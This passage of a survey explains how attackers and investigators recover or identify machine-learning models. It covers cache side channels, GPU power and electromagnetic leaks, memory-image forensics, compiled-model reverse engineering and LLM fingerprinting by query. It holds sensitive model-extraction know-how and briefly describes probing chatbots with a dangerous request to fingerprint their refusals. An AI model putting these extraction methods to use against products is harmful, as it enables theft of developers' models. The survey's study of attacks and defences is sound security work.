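A second technique, Prime+Probe, doesn't need a shared copy of the library. The attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and then times how long the data takes to load again. If the victim has run code that uses the same part of the cache, some of the attacker's data will have been removed and will take longer to load. The results are noisier because anything else loaded into that part of the cache has the same effect.

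Both techniques reveal only which location in the cache or library the victim used. To interpret this, the attacker works out beforehand from the library's public source code where the function for each type of layer sits in the compiled program.

### Counting layers in TensorFlow

Hong and colleagues' attack, DeepRecon, monitors ten functions in a 2018 prerelease of TensorFlow 1.9. One runs at the start of each query, so the attacker can separate one prediction from the next. Another runs when training updates a layer. Each of the other eight runs once for every element of a particular type in the network, so the attacker can count those elements during a single prediction. The eight types are convolutional and fully connected layers, which contain most of the weights, two kinds of pooling layer, which shrink the image, and four smaller operations.

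The test covered 13 well-known image networks. For two of them, VGG19 and ResNet50, the counts were nearly perfect. The observed values below are averages over ten attacks, each on one randomly chosen prediction:

| Attribute | VGG19, actual | VGG19, observed | ResNet50, actual | ResNet50, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 16 | 16.2 | 53 | 54.7 |
| Fully connected layers | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
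| Softmax functions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU functions | 18 | 18 | 49 | 48.9 |
| Max-pooling layers | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Average-pooling layers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Merges of two branches | 0 | 0.6 | 16 | 15.9 |
| Bias additions | 19 | 18.7 | 50 | 49.8 |

The errors total 1.1 out of 62 for VGG19 and 2.3 out of about 170 for ResNet50. When the attacker watched ten predictions in a row, the errors were 2.3 for VGG19 and 2.9 for ResNet50. The paper's text gives slightly different averages, 2.6 and 3.1, but the errors are small either way.

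The counts were much less accurate for some other networks. The attack found 98.7 merges in ResNet101, which has 32, and 151.7 in ResNet152, which has 50. Hong and colleagues attribute their errors to chance events, such as background programs disturbing the cache or the victim calling a function at the moment of measurement. But chance can't easily explain the extra merges, because short and long attacks found the same average number. A repeated error would mislead someone trying to rebuild the network from the counts, but it does less harm to someone who only wants to recognise the network and has already recorded the same wrong counts.

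The attacker rebuilds ResNet50 from the order of the calls as well as their number. The pooling and merge operations divide the sequence into blocks. ResNets contain two standard blocks, one with four convolutional layers and one with three, so counting the layers in each block identifies its type. The attack also recovered the sequence of VGG16 without errors, but two published variants of that network have the same layers in the same order. They differ in the width of some filters, the small grids of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image. DeepRecon doesn't measure the size of layers, so it can't tell the two variants apart.

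Hong and colleagues trained decision trees to recognise known networks. These classifiers apply a series of yes/no tests to the counts. The researchers recorded 50 observations of each of the 13 networks and repeatedly held back a fifth of the observations for testing. The best tree was 100% accurate and the average accuracy was 90.46%, compared with 7.7% for guessing. The average, about one mistake in ten, is a better guide to what an attacker could expect than the researchers' description of the trees as potentially perfect predictors.

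An attacker might do better by identifying the network's family first and then the member of that family. The trees classified the family, out of five, with an average accuracy of 99.38%, and the member with an accuracy of at least 98.67%. If errors in the two steps are independent, the attacker would identify the right network about 98% of the time. These figures all assume that the victim uses one of the 13 networks.

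### From the architecture to public weights

Developers of image classifiers often start with a network that someone else has trained. They freeze the early layers, leaving their weights unchanged, and train only the last few layers on their own data. An attacker who recognises the network can then download the weights of the frozen layers.

DeepRecon can also show how many layers the developer froze, because TensorFlow calls one of the ten watched functions for each layer that it updates during training. VGG16, for example, has 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. If the attacker counts updates to only three layers, the developer froze the 13 convolutional layers, and they still have their original weights. This works only if the attacker is on the machine while the developer trains the model. An attacker with access only to the finished product would have to guess how many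 layers the developer froze.

Hong and colleagues argue that an attacker who also has some of the training data could estimate the remaining weights by training the last layers independently. They didn't test this, and the resulting layers would probably behave like the victim's without having the same weights.

The experiments identify only the architecture. Anyone can download ResNet50 with weights from several different training runs, and the function calls are the same for all of them. An attacker who finds a match with ResNet50 therefore knows which weights to try, but still needs other evidence that the product contains them.

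### Measuring layers through matrix sizes

Yan and colleagues targeted the linear algebra libraries OpenBLAS and Intel MKL, which sit one level below the framework. A framework computes most layers as matrix multiplications, and the matrix sizes depend on the layer sizes. If an attacker can measure the matrix sizes, they can use simple arithmetic to find the layer widths that DeepRecon misses.

The measurement is possible because these libraries don't multiply large matrices in one go. They cut them into blocks that fit in the cache and process the blocks in nested loops. Each pass through a loop calls functions that copy a block and multiply it, so an attacker who watches the copying functions can count the blocks. The block size is a constant in OpenBLAS's public code. OpenBLAS divides whatever is left at the end equally between the last two blocks, and the attacker estimates their size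 from how long they take:

length = (*b* − 2) × *P* + 2 × (*t*_last / *t*_full) × *P*

Here *b* is the number of blocks, *P* is the full block size, and *t*_last and *t*_full are the times taken by the last block and a full block. On the computer in the experiment, *P* was 512 for one of the dimensions. If an attacker counted five blocks and the last took three-quarters as long as a full one, the length would be 3 × 512 + 2 × 0.75 × 512 = 2,304.

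The next step is to work back from the matrices to the layer. A filter of width *R* covers a patch of the image *R* values wide and *R* high. The patch also has a depth, *D*, because the previous layer produced one version of the image for each of its own filters. The framework writes all *D* × *R*² values of a patch into one column of the input matrix, so this matrix has *D* × *R*² rows. The previous layer's output matrix has *D* rows. Dividing one by the other leaves *R*²:

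filter width = √(rows of this layer's input matrix / rows of the previous layer's output matrix)

For example, if the input matrix has 576 rows and the previous output matrix has 64, then 576 / 64 = 9, so the filter is 3 wide. This assumes square filters, which are by far the most common.

The requirement that such results be whole numbers also helps when a measurement is imprecise. The method can't measure some dimensions exactly if they are less than about twice the block size. In ResNet-50, Yan and colleagues measured 3,072 columns at the output of one layer, but could only narrow the input of the next to between 524 and 1,536. A pooling layer of width *w* divides the number of columns by *w*², and the only whole-number width that gives a result in that range is 2, which gives 768 columns.

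Two other clues show how the layers connect. A longer pause before a multiplication suggests that the network is first merging the outputs of two earlier layers. Those outputs must have the same dimensions, which narrows down which layer produced the second one.

### How far the search shrinks

The 2018 version of *Cache Telepathy* reports that the attack on OpenBLAS cut the number of possible architectures for VGG-16 from more than 10³⁵ to 16. The first number is for an attacker who already knows the number and types of layers. Each convolutional layer can have one of 32 filter counts and one of 11 filter widths, which makes 352 designs, and each fully connected layer can have one of six sizes. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers, so there are 352¹³ × 6³ ≈ 2.8 × 10³⁵ possible architectures.

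Yan and colleagues revised the starting figure when they presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2020. VGG-16 repeats some of its layers, and the new figure counts only the five distinct ones, which gives 352⁵ ≈ 5.4 × 10¹² candidates. This is a fairer comparison because the attack's measurements covered only those five. The attack still narrows these to 16. It can't distinguish a pooling layer from a filter that moves in larger steps, and two possibilities at each of the four transitions between the five layers would account for the 2⁴ = 16 remaining candidates.

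The 2020 version also reports how the results depend on the library and the technique:

| Attack | Candidates for VGG-16 | Candidates for ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | more than 5.4 × 10¹² | more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Flush+Reload on OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe on OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload on MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe on MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

MKL is closed-source, but this protected it only partly. Yan and colleagues worked out its block sizes by feeding it larger and larger matrices and noting when the number of blocks went up. MKL resisted the attack better mainly because it handles small matrices differently, without the copying steps, and Prime+Probe was too noisy to follow this. Intel presumably chose this design for speed.

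If an attacker has to train every remaining candidate to see which works best, the cost depends on how many are left. Assuming two GPU-days per network at $3 an hour, Yan and colleagues estimate about $2,000 for the 16 candidates and $74,000 for the 512. The 6,144 candidates left by the better attack on MKL would cost more than $884,000.

Identifying a public base model is easier than narrowing down all 5.4 trillion combinations, because nearly all of them are networks that nobody has built. If the product uses one of 13 known networks, the attacker needs only log2(13) ≈ 3.7 bits of information to identify it, and DeepRecon's rougher counts are usually enough. Exact layer sizes are more useful when the architecture is private, or when published variants differ only in those sizes.

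### Why the weights stay hidden

Hong and colleagues also checked whether DeepRecon could recover a model's weights. They changed the weights and the inputs while a testing tool recorded which lines of TensorFlow's code ran, and the same lines ran each time. A processor uses the same instructions to multiply by 0.2 as by 0.7, so an attacker who sees only which instructions ran can't tell the two weights apart. Hong and colleagues suspect that this limit applies to every cache attack that monitors a neural network's instructions, and that recovering the weights would be as hard as reading the victim's memory directly.

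*Cache Telepathy* also recovers the architecture but not the weights. Yan and colleagues expect the attacker to train an imitation with that architecture on the product's answers, as in MITRE's *Extract AI Model* technique.

### Sharing a machine and a library

Both attacks require a program running on the victim's processor, so they don't work against a company that keeps its model on its own servers and lets no outsiders run code there, or against a cloud customer who rents a whole machine. Yan and colleagues point out that some cloud services for machine learning let customers upload their own code, which would let an attacker run such a program. But their experiment and DeepRecon's each used two ordinary programs under one operating system on a single workstation. Neither team attacked a real cloud service, where virtual machines normally separate customers.

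Flush+Reload also requires a shared copy of the library. Users of the same personal computer normally share one. In a cloud, customers usually have separate copies, which share memory only if the provider uses page deduplication, a feature that merges identical pieces of memory. In 2018, Yan and colleagues described deduplication as widespread in public clouds, but the 2020 version of their paper reports that most providers turn it off for security. Prime+Probe had therefore become the more realistic technique for cloud attacks by 2020. A developer can remove the shared copy on any machine by building the library into the product's own program.

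Even without a shared copy, the attacker has to know which library the victim uses, and preferably which version. DeepRecon's list of functions applies to one prerelease of TensorFlow, so anyone attacking another version or framework would have to check the list again or make a new one.

### Decoys and other defences

A cache attack shows that someone called a function, but not who. Hong and colleagues used this to hide a model behind a decoy. While ResNet50 made predictions, a second program trained a tiny network with the same copy of TensorFlow and called many of the same functions:

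| Decoy network | Errors in the counts | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 17.88 s |
| One convolutional layer | 1,282 | 23.79 s |
| One convolutional layer and one ReLU | 1,612 | 23.85 s |
| Two convolutional layers, two ReLUs and a merge | 2,211 | 26.26 s |

The paper's text gives the range as 1,283 to 2,211 errors and calls the defence exceedingly effective. With the defence, predictions took 33% to 47% longer, which many commercial services would find hard to accept.

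The decoys also hide the model less well than the large error totals suggest. The simplest decoy multiplied the apparent number of convolutional layers by seven, but the attacker still counted 47 ReLUs, close to the true 49. ReLUs were the most informative attribute in the decision trees, and none of the other 12 networks has a number closer to 47. The larger decoys hid the number of ReLUs too, but with every decoy the attacker still counted about one max-pooling and one average-pooling layer. Among the 13 networks, only the three ResNets have one of each, so an attacker who ignored the inflated counts could still identify the ResNet family. A decoy with pooling layers might prevent this. Hong and colleagues suggest changing the decoy while it runs, but they didn't test any of their decoys against an attacker who knew about them.

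Their other defence rearranges the model itself by splitting the first three of ResNet50's 16 blocks into several paths that give the same result, so the attacker sees extra layers. This raised the errors to 29 and the time per prediction to 24.03 seconds. It slows prediction about as much as the smallest decoy but hides much less.

Changing the linear algebra library is also unattractive, because the blocks that reveal the matrix sizes also make the multiplication fast. In 2018, Yan and colleagues thought that using blocks less aggressively would make two of the three dimensions difficult to recover, but by 2020 they had concluded that it would make the attack only slightly harder.

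A better option is to divide up the cache. Some Intel server processors can reserve separate parts of the last-level cache for different programs, which stops one program from observing another through it. Yan and colleagues expect a moderate loss of speed. Dividing the cache also protects every library at once, whereas a decoy has to imitate a particular model.

### GPUs and language models

Most large language models run on GPUs, which limits how well the 2018 attacks apply to them. *Cache Telepathy* needs the matrix multiplications to run on the main processor, so it doesn't work when a GPU does them. DeepRecon may be less affected. The functions it monitors belong to a part of TensorFlow that runs no matter which hardware does the arithmetic, and Hong and colleagues expect the attack to work with GPUs too. But their published counts come from image networks on a machine with an Intel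 processor, and language models usually run on different software.

Recent experiments confirm that caches still leak, though the attacks targeted users' text rather than the model's architecture. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attack on language models that run on a user's own computer. It uses the model file, which programs such as llama.cpp map into memory so that several copies of the program can share it. An attacker who can share this file can normally also read it, and so already has the weights. With sharing turned off, llama.cpp took 17% longer to load a model and used nearly 32% more memory when running two or more copies. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs a local model's output from the smallest level of the cache, which requires the attacker to run on the same core as the victim. The measurements are noisy because this cache is small and the difference between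 a fast and a slow load is slight.

Moving the arithmetic to a GPU doesn't always hide it from programs on the main processor. On Apple's M1 chip, the GPU and main processor share a system-level cache. *SLAC* (2026) used this cache to observe the GPU from a program on the main processor, and recovered up to 94.8% of the keywords in users' prompts and up to 88.9% of the output tokens. The models were TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, which are much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

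Other attacks work from inside the GPU. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes Leaky DNN, in which the attacker and the victim take turns on the same GPU. Delays when the GPU switches between them reveal the types and order of the victim's layers, which DeepRecon also recovers. The original attack relied on Nvidia's performance counters, which ordinary users can no longer access, according to *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025). On an Nvidia A6000, *MoEcho* (2025) also used performance counters, along with a cache that the GPU uses to look up memory addresses. It targeted mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, and recovered most of the sequence of subnetworks that a model used.

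Chaudhuri and colleagues used power and temperature readings instead of caches or counters. Nvidia's GPUs report these readings to any user, even when the provider has divided one GPU among several customers. The researchers recorded them seven times a second for two minutes while a model ran, and trained a classifier on the results. It assigned eight public language models to four families with an average accuracy of 89%, and identified the exact model within the two larger families every time. Accuracy stayed at about 89% when a second program kept the GPU busy. The attacker doesn't need to share a library with the victim or know which one the victim uses.

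This is the closest recent equivalent of DeepRecon, and it has the same weakness, which is that the classifier chooses from a short list of models it was trained on. None of the eight models has more than about three billion weights, and two of the four families consist of a single model. All eight have both an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, whereas most current chatbots have only a decoder. Two fine-tuned versions of the same model do the same amount of arithmetic, so their power use would probably be similar. That would help an attacker recognise the base model, but not tell which fine-tuned version a product contains.

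Providers can stop this attack by hiding the readings. When Chaudhuri and colleagues informed Nvidia, the company replied that customers with sensitive workloads should turn the readings off, and that it was considering how much it could safely expose.

Physical measurements can also get past the limit that protected the weights in 2018. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) held a probe close to a GPU and recorded its electromagnetic radiation, which depends on the numbers the GPU is processing as well as on the instructions. The attacker guesses the value of a weight, predicts how the GPU's energy use should vary over many known inputs, and keeps the guess that best matches the recording. They extracted weights this way from a small image network with two layers of 32 filters each. For language models, they report only an exploratory analysis, in which they detected a signal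 from a metre away and through glass.

Extracting billions of weights like this would be a huge task. But Horvath and colleagues point out that many developers take an open base model and train only a LoRA adapter, so an attacker who has identified the base needs to extract only the adapter. Even an adapter can have millions of weights, far more than the network in their experiment.

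## Recovering a model from its program or memory

Anyone who can copy a device's memory while its model is running has the model's weights, because the processor has to read them from memory. It is harder to find the weights among gigabytes of other data, work out which layer each block belongs to, and run the model on another computer. Open-source libraries make this much easier, because a framework such as PyTorch keeps every model in the same kinds of data structure and its source code shows how those structures are laid out.

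### Finding the weights in memory

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents AiP, a tool for investigating accidents and attacks. The paper's example is a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. Some devices keep training their models after delivery, so the manufacturer's original file may differ from the model running in the car. AiP recovers the running model from a memory image, a copy of everything in a computer's memory at one moment.

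Developers usually write PyTorch and TensorFlow programs in Python. Python's garbage collector, which frees memory that a program no longer needs, tracks the program's objects. AiP searches these objects for one that looks like a complete model. It then follows pointers (stored memory addresses) to the model's layers, records their names and shapes, and looks for the matching tensors, the blocks of numbers that hold the weights.

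If the model runs on a GPU, the weights are in the GPU's memory as one long row of numbers without labels. Main memory records where each layer's numbers begin, so AiP needs a copy of both memories. In one example, AiP found three candidate tensors for the first layer of MobileNetV1, an image network. Only one had the right shape, 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, so AiP read 864 numbers starting at the address stored with it.

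Oygenblik and colleagues tested five network designs in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch. AiP recovered every layer and every weight of all 30 models, and the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals. The largest model had 94.6 million weights. Recovery took one to eleven minutes with PyTorch and from 17 minutes to almost six hours with TensorFlow. TensorFlow's model objects don't always point to their tensors, so AiP had to search for them and reject leftovers from earlier calculations. Supporting another version of a framework required only three to five new definitions of data structures.

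### Matching the code as well as the structure

If a developer has added a new type of layer to a published model, AiP recovers the layer's weights but not its code. The weights are of little use to an investigator who doesn't know what calculation to perform with them. Converting the model to ONNX, a standard file format for neural networks, doesn't help, because ONNX also needs a definition of every custom layer.

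*Achieving Zen*, which Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, describes ZEN, a tool that recovers the code too. Python keeps each function in memory as bytecode, a compiled form that the interpreter runs. ZEN collects all the functions in the program and keeps those that use the types of layer found in the model. It then has both the model's structure (the number of weights and the types, shapes and connections of the layers) and the code that implements those layers.

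ZEN compares both with a reference collection of known base models. The researchers built the collection by running each base model and processing its memory image in the same way. The comparison has four steps:

1. ZEN shortlists the base models that share at least one function with the product, with identical bytecode.
2. It gives each one a score from 0 to 1 for similarity of structure. The connections between layers count for more than their sizes, because developers can easily make a layer wider without changing the overall design.
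3. It scores the similarity of the code. For each function in the product, it picks out up to three similar functions in the base model by features such as variable names and the number of arguments. It then turns the bytecode back into approximate source code and compares the text, because different versions of Python compile the same source into different bytecode.
4. It combines the two scores and chooses the base model with the highest result.

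The published scores fit a weighted average in which code counts three times as much as structure:

combined score = 0.25 × structure + 0.75 × code

The values of the weights play no part in the match, so it doesn't matter what data the developer used for training.

ZEN then lists the functions that the developer changed or added. The investigator downloads the base model and sets up the software it needs. While the base model's program is running, ZEN overwrites the changed functions, inserts the new ones and corrects the addresses they use to call each other. With the recovered weights loaded, the patched program behaves like the product. The investigator already has the product's own weights and uses the base model to run them, whereas in the attacks described so far, an outsider identifies the base model to download weights.

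### The drone example

Oygenblik and colleagues illustrate the method with a drone whose manufacturer has altered the architecture of its image-recognition model and encrypted the weights. An investigator wants to know whether someone could fool the model.

The memory image contains the weights in decrypted form, 9.3 million of them in 230 tensors and 34 layers. It also contains 59,054 functions, far too many to examine by hand. ZEN narrows these to the 342 that belong to the model and compares the model with its reference collection. The best match is YOLOv5, a widely used model for detecting objects in pictures, with 0.82 for structure and 0.98 for code:

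0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.205 + 0.735 = 0.94

The structure score is lower because the standard YOLOv5 has only 177 tensors and 7.2 million weights. Nearly all the code is the same, but the developer changed three functions and added eight functions and nine classes (groups of related functions and data), including one for a type of layer called involution.

After ZEN patched YOLOv5, the recovered model scored 0.413 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, the same as the original. The investigator could then generate misleading pictures with a white-box technique, which succeeded 82.3% of the time.

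The drone is hypothetical, and its figures come from HIC-YOLOv5, a published research model that the team ran on an ordinary Linux computer. The example therefore shows that the analysis works, but not how hard it would be to copy a real drone's memory.

### How much the perfect score shows

ZEN correctly attributed all 21 models and got them all running again. But seven of them were the base models in the reference collection, so only the 14 customised models were a real test. Even if those 14 were a random sample of products, getting all of them right would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 19%, at 95% confidence. The task was also fairly easy, because ZEN had only seven base models to choose from.

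The correct base was always in the collection, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it is missing. An investigator might notice its absence from the scores, because correct matches scored at least 0.44 and wrong ones no more than about 0.35. The investigator could treat anything below 0.4 as "no match", but nobody has tested such a threshold on new models.

The most heavily customised model was MobileNetV3, in which 15 of the 18 functions (83.3%) were new or changed compared with its base. A version of YOLOv8 had 406 new or changed functions, but these were only 56.8% of its 715.

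The code contributed much more than the structure. On code alone, ZEN would have matched all 14 customised models correctly. On structure alone, it would have got two wrong and been unable to decide on a third:

| Customised model | True base | Structure score, true base | Best structure score, wrong base | Code score, true base | Best code score, wrong base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-SPD | YOLOv8 | 0.46 | 0.58 (YOLOv5) | 0.63 | 0.15 |
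| ResNet-SE | ResNet | 0.47 | 0.47 (MobileNetV2) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| nanoGPT with LoRA | nanoGPT | 0.55 | 0.58 (ResNet) | 0.61 | 0.15 |

The last of these errors would have been absurd, because nanoGPT generates text and ResNet classifies pictures.

However, a match doesn't prove that a product contains the matched model's weights, because models can share code without sharing weights. ZEN matched Llama 3 to Llama 2 with a structure score of 0.99. Their designs do match, but Meta trained Llama 3 separately, and the version tested has 8.0 billion weights to Llama 2's 6.7 billion. An investigator who has the product's weights can settle the question by comparing them directly with the published ones, which ZEN doesn't do.

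The evidence that the recovered models work is stronger for image models than for large language models. The recovered image models were exactly as accurate as the originals. For the Llama models, whose training data is not public, the researchers read the output for 100 text samples and judged whether it was reasonable. This check could miss a small error in the recovered model.

The language models also ran on fairly simple code. An inference engine such as vLLM has its own implementation of each architecture, so a product running on it might not resemble a reference image made with the model's original code. In ZEN's experiment, a rewritten version of Llama 2 with an almost identical structure got a code score of only 0.62. An investigator would probably need reference images for each engine. Even then, the code couldn't distinguish Llama from Yi in vLLM, which uses the same implementation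 for both.

### Compiled models

A developer can use a deep learning compiler, such as TVM, to turn a model into a compact program that runs without Python or the original framework. The current version of ZEN can't analyse such a program. ZEN's developers believe the method would extend to C and C++, but they haven't built that version. Other tools can recover much of a compiled model, partly because the compiler leaves recognisable patterns in the program.

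The compiler TVM produces three files: the compiled code, the connections between the layers, and the weights. Zhang, Wang and Wu's *LibSteal* considers an attacker who has only the code. Each layer's function begins by checking the dimensions of its input. In an example from VGG16, the function checks that the dimensions are 1, 64, 32 and 32, and calls an error function with "TVM" in its name if they are not. The attacker learns the size of the layer from the check and identifies the compiler from the error function's name.

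LibSteal then compiles many possible layers with the same input and output dimensions and compares them with the unknown function. The function from VGG16 had a similarity of 0.94 to a max-pooling layer, 0.52 to an average-pooling layer and 0.27 to a convolutional layer, so LibSteal correctly chose max pooling.

Across four image networks, LibSteal recovered 63% to 91% of the layers. It missed many because identical layers share one function, and the code alone doesn't show how often the program runs it. Zhang, Wang and Wu trained the recovered architectures from scratch, and the resulting models were 0.1 to 8.2 percentage points less accurate than the originals. LibSteal's only reason for not recovering weights is that it doesn't use the file that contains them. An attacker with all three files could rebuild the exact model.

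Two other tools, DnD and BTD, recover both weights and architecture from the program file. *NEUROSCOPE*, by Wu, Zou and colleagues, reports that DnD looks for code patterns typical of TVM and another compiler, Glow. BTD uses machine learning to recognise each layer's operation in programs for x86 processors, the type in most PCs. It needs separate training for different versions and settings of the same compiler. An attacker must therefore identify the compiler before using either tool. Compiling a model hides the framework, but an attacker who identifies the compiler learns how to read the model.

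Wu and colleagues wanted a method that works with any compiler, including those that chip makers keep secret. Their tool, NeuroScope, watches the numbers that go into and come out of each operation while the model runs on a device such as a smart camera. A convolution has the same mathematical effect whichever compiler produced the code. NeuroScope works in five steps:

1. It makes the model run on the device's main processor, because the inside of a special AI chip is hard to observe. Deleting the chip's software library or changing a settings file was enough on the devices tested.
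2. It searches the program for functions with several nested loops and instructions that process many numbers at once, which are typical of neural networks, and checks which of them run.
3. It records which memory addresses each function reads and writes most often, and copies the data stored there.
4. A classifier identifies the operation from the data, and further networks estimate details such as the width of a filter. For example, an operation called ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an output full of zeros suggests that the layer includes one.
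5. If one operation's output is another's input, NeuroScope connects them.

The classifier learned from 1.2 million artificial examples of 12 operations and correctly identified 98% of new examples. In tests with four small networks on two circuit boards, NeuroScope recovered the complete architecture in 92% to 100% of attempts. All the errors came from confusing average pooling with max pooling.

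The team also tested NeuroScope on a model that the chip maker NXP supplies with one of its boards, compiled with closed-source software. NeuroScope found 58 operations in the same arrangement as MobileNet v2, a popular public network. Wu and colleagues couldn't confirm the match because they had no access to the original model. But when they used a public copy of MobileNet v2 to prepare misleading pictures, NXP's model made more errors on them than on pictures prepared with a different network, ResNet-50. At a medium level of distortion, its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 37.6% on the MobileNet v2 pictures and to 49.9% on the ResNet-50 pictures. This is consistent with NXP's model being MobileNet v2, although a single comparison can't prove it.

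NeuroScope doesn't recover weights, and it doesn't yet support the transformer blocks that make up most language models. It also fails on devices that can't fall back on the main processor, such as Nvidia's Jetson boards running its TensorRT software.

| Tool | What the user needs | Architecture | Weights | Code of custom layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiP | Image of main and GPU memory | Yes | Yes | No |
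| ZEN | Memory image of a Python program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DnD and BTD | Unencrypted program from a supported compiler | Yes | Yes | No |
| LibSteal | Compiled code from TVM | In part | No | No |
| NeuroScope | Running device that allows debugging | Yes | No | No |

### Encryption, obfuscation and damaged images

Encrypting the model's file stops DnD, BTD and LibSteal, which analyse a program without running it, but not AiP or ZEN, which read the decrypted copy in memory.

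Encrypting the memory is much more effective. Some processors have secure enclaves, protected areas that other programs on the machine can't read. Oygenblik and colleagues say in their paper on AiP that the tool would still work if someone obtained the enclave's contents, but enclaves are designed to prevent that. If the model runs on a GPU, the protection has to cover the GPU's memory too.

Obfuscation means making a program hard to understand, for instance by renaming its functions or adding useless code. ZEN argues that this can't hide a model, because the program must still call the standard operations of software such as CUDA. That is a good reason to expect ZEN to find the layers, but a less convincing reason to expect it to identify the base model. ZEN's code score depends partly on variable names, and it shortlists only models that share at least one function with identical bytecode.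 It might therefore find no candidates if a developer automatically rewrote every function or used a different version of Python from the reference collection. None of the 21 test models was deliberately obfuscated. AiP and LibSteal assume that the software isn't obfuscated, and Wu and colleagues leave the question to future work.

A company could also load a second model as a decoy. ZEN would recover both models, and its developers think few companies would use the extra memory needed for a large decoy.

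A memory image can be inconsistent if the program keeps running while the investigator copies its memory. The researchers tested AiP on two models that were still being trained. They copied the memory ten times, five minutes apart, and each recovered model performed exactly like the original at that moment. ZEN checks for damaged functions and ignores them, which avoids errors but could leave out something the model needs.

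All of these tools rely on familiar software. If a company wrote its own framework, an investigator would have to work out its data structures before AiP or ZEN could find anything. Few companies are likely to give up PyTorch just to make recovery harder.

### Investigators and thieves

Safety checks are the clearest legitimate use of model recovery. Oygenblik and colleagues planted backdoors in traffic-sign models, so that a small mark on a sign made the model classify the sign as a speed limit. A black-box test took 41 to 58 hours per model and found no backdoors. After AiP recovered the models, a white-box test took about an hour and a half and found the backdoor in all 24 poisoned models, with four false alarms.

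ZEN can also help to enforce licences. Ultralytics publishes YOLOv8 under terms that require some commercial users to buy a licence. As a trial, Oygenblik and colleagues treated YOLOv10, a legitimate extension of YOLOv8 from Tsinghua University, as a suspect product. ZEN traced it to YOLOv8 with a combined score of 0.77 (0.34 for structure and 0.92 for code) and found modules with "ultralytics" in their names. Findings like these would be good evidence that a product contains Ultralytics' code but, as with Llama 3, wouldn't show that it contains the base model's weights.

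A thief could use the same tools. Copying a computer's entire memory normally takes administrator rights or physical possession of the device. An investigator may get these through a court order, and a thief may get them by breaking in. The thief then has the product's own weights, including everything the developer added to the base model, and can use ZEN to make them run. AiP's code is public, but many thieves won't need it, because some products, including many phone apps, store the model in an ordinary file that anyone can copy. The tools matter most for products whose makers took more care to protect the model. A secure enclave would keep thieves out of those products, but it would also keep out any investigator the manufacturer refuses to help.

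## What an attacker gains from knowing the base model

An attacker who can't copy a product's memory may still be able to identify its model by questioning the product. If the model is a lightly adapted public one, the attacker can then download nearly all of its weights. The missing weights may be less than 1% of the total, but they can be the only ones worth stealing. Even without them, the attacker can use the public model to prepare attacks on the product.

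### Asking a model what it is

Asking a model "what model are you?" is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that only a few models can give their own name, and that most of those give only the family, such as Llama or Phi. Others give a wrong answer. Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B gave its name as GPT-3, probably because its training data included text written by OpenAI's models. A developer can also put a false name in the system prompt.

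LLMmap uses questions that different models answer differently, but that one model answers in much the same way whatever its system prompt or temperature. The researchers chose eight from about 50 candidates, adding at each step the question that raised accuracy most. Some ask who created the model or how large its training dataset is, and even a wrong answer is useful if the model gives it consistently. The others include a greeting in a mixture of languages, and also a dangerous request, which most models refuse in characteristic words.

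A small neural network then compares the replies with those of 42 known models. It learned from 75 simulated applications per model, with varying system prompts and temperatures. Some applications also gave the model retrieved documents or told it to reason step by step. In tests with settings absent from the training data, LLMmap identified the model 95.35% of the time on average with eight questions, and about 90% of the time with three. Accuracy was lowest, at about 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which LLMmap tended to confuse with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of the same model. That mistake matters little to an attacker, because Smaug's public records name its base model.

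A second version of LLMmap can recognise models that were not in its training data. It reduces each model's replies to a signature, a list of 384 numbers, and looks for the nearest signature in a database. Anyone can add a new model to the database without retraining the network. Accuracy was 91% for models from the training data and 81% for models added later. If the product's model is not in the database, the attacker can use an additional classifier to detect this. The classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

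The 42 models all date from 2024 or earlier. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 94 models, many of them much newer, by asking for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet". Models give the same answers to most of these requests, but each also has some unusual answers that it repeats. For a smell, most models might answer "lavender" while one repeatedly answers "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground.

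Parikh's method needs no neural network. It counts how often each known model gives each answer, and then scores every model *m* against the product's answers:

score(*m*) = sum over all answers of log[(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1 × *V*)]

Here *n* is the number of times the model gave that answer in earlier samples, *N* is the number of samples, and *V* is the number of different answers that all the models gave to the question, plus one. The 0.1 prevents a single unexpected answer from ruling a model out. Suppose a product returns "petrichor", which model *A* gave in all six of its samples and model *B* in none. If the two models were equally likely before, this answer alone makes *A* 6.1 / 0.1 = 61 times as likely as *B*.

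| Questions, asked once each | Exact model identified | Family identified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100.0% |

Guessing would identify the exact model 1.1% of the time. The method also worked on commercial services. In an audit of 96 that offer open models, its result matched the advertised model for 92. In a blind test on another host, it identified all ten models, although with so few models the true success rate could be as low as 69%.

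### Questions for a real product

Parikh sent most of the questions without a system prompt, which a real product nearly always has. When the prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. Giving the model a name and personality lowered it by 9 to 16 points. Asking more questions made up for much of the loss, and Parikh still identified 91% to 94% of the models by asking 31 questions four times each.

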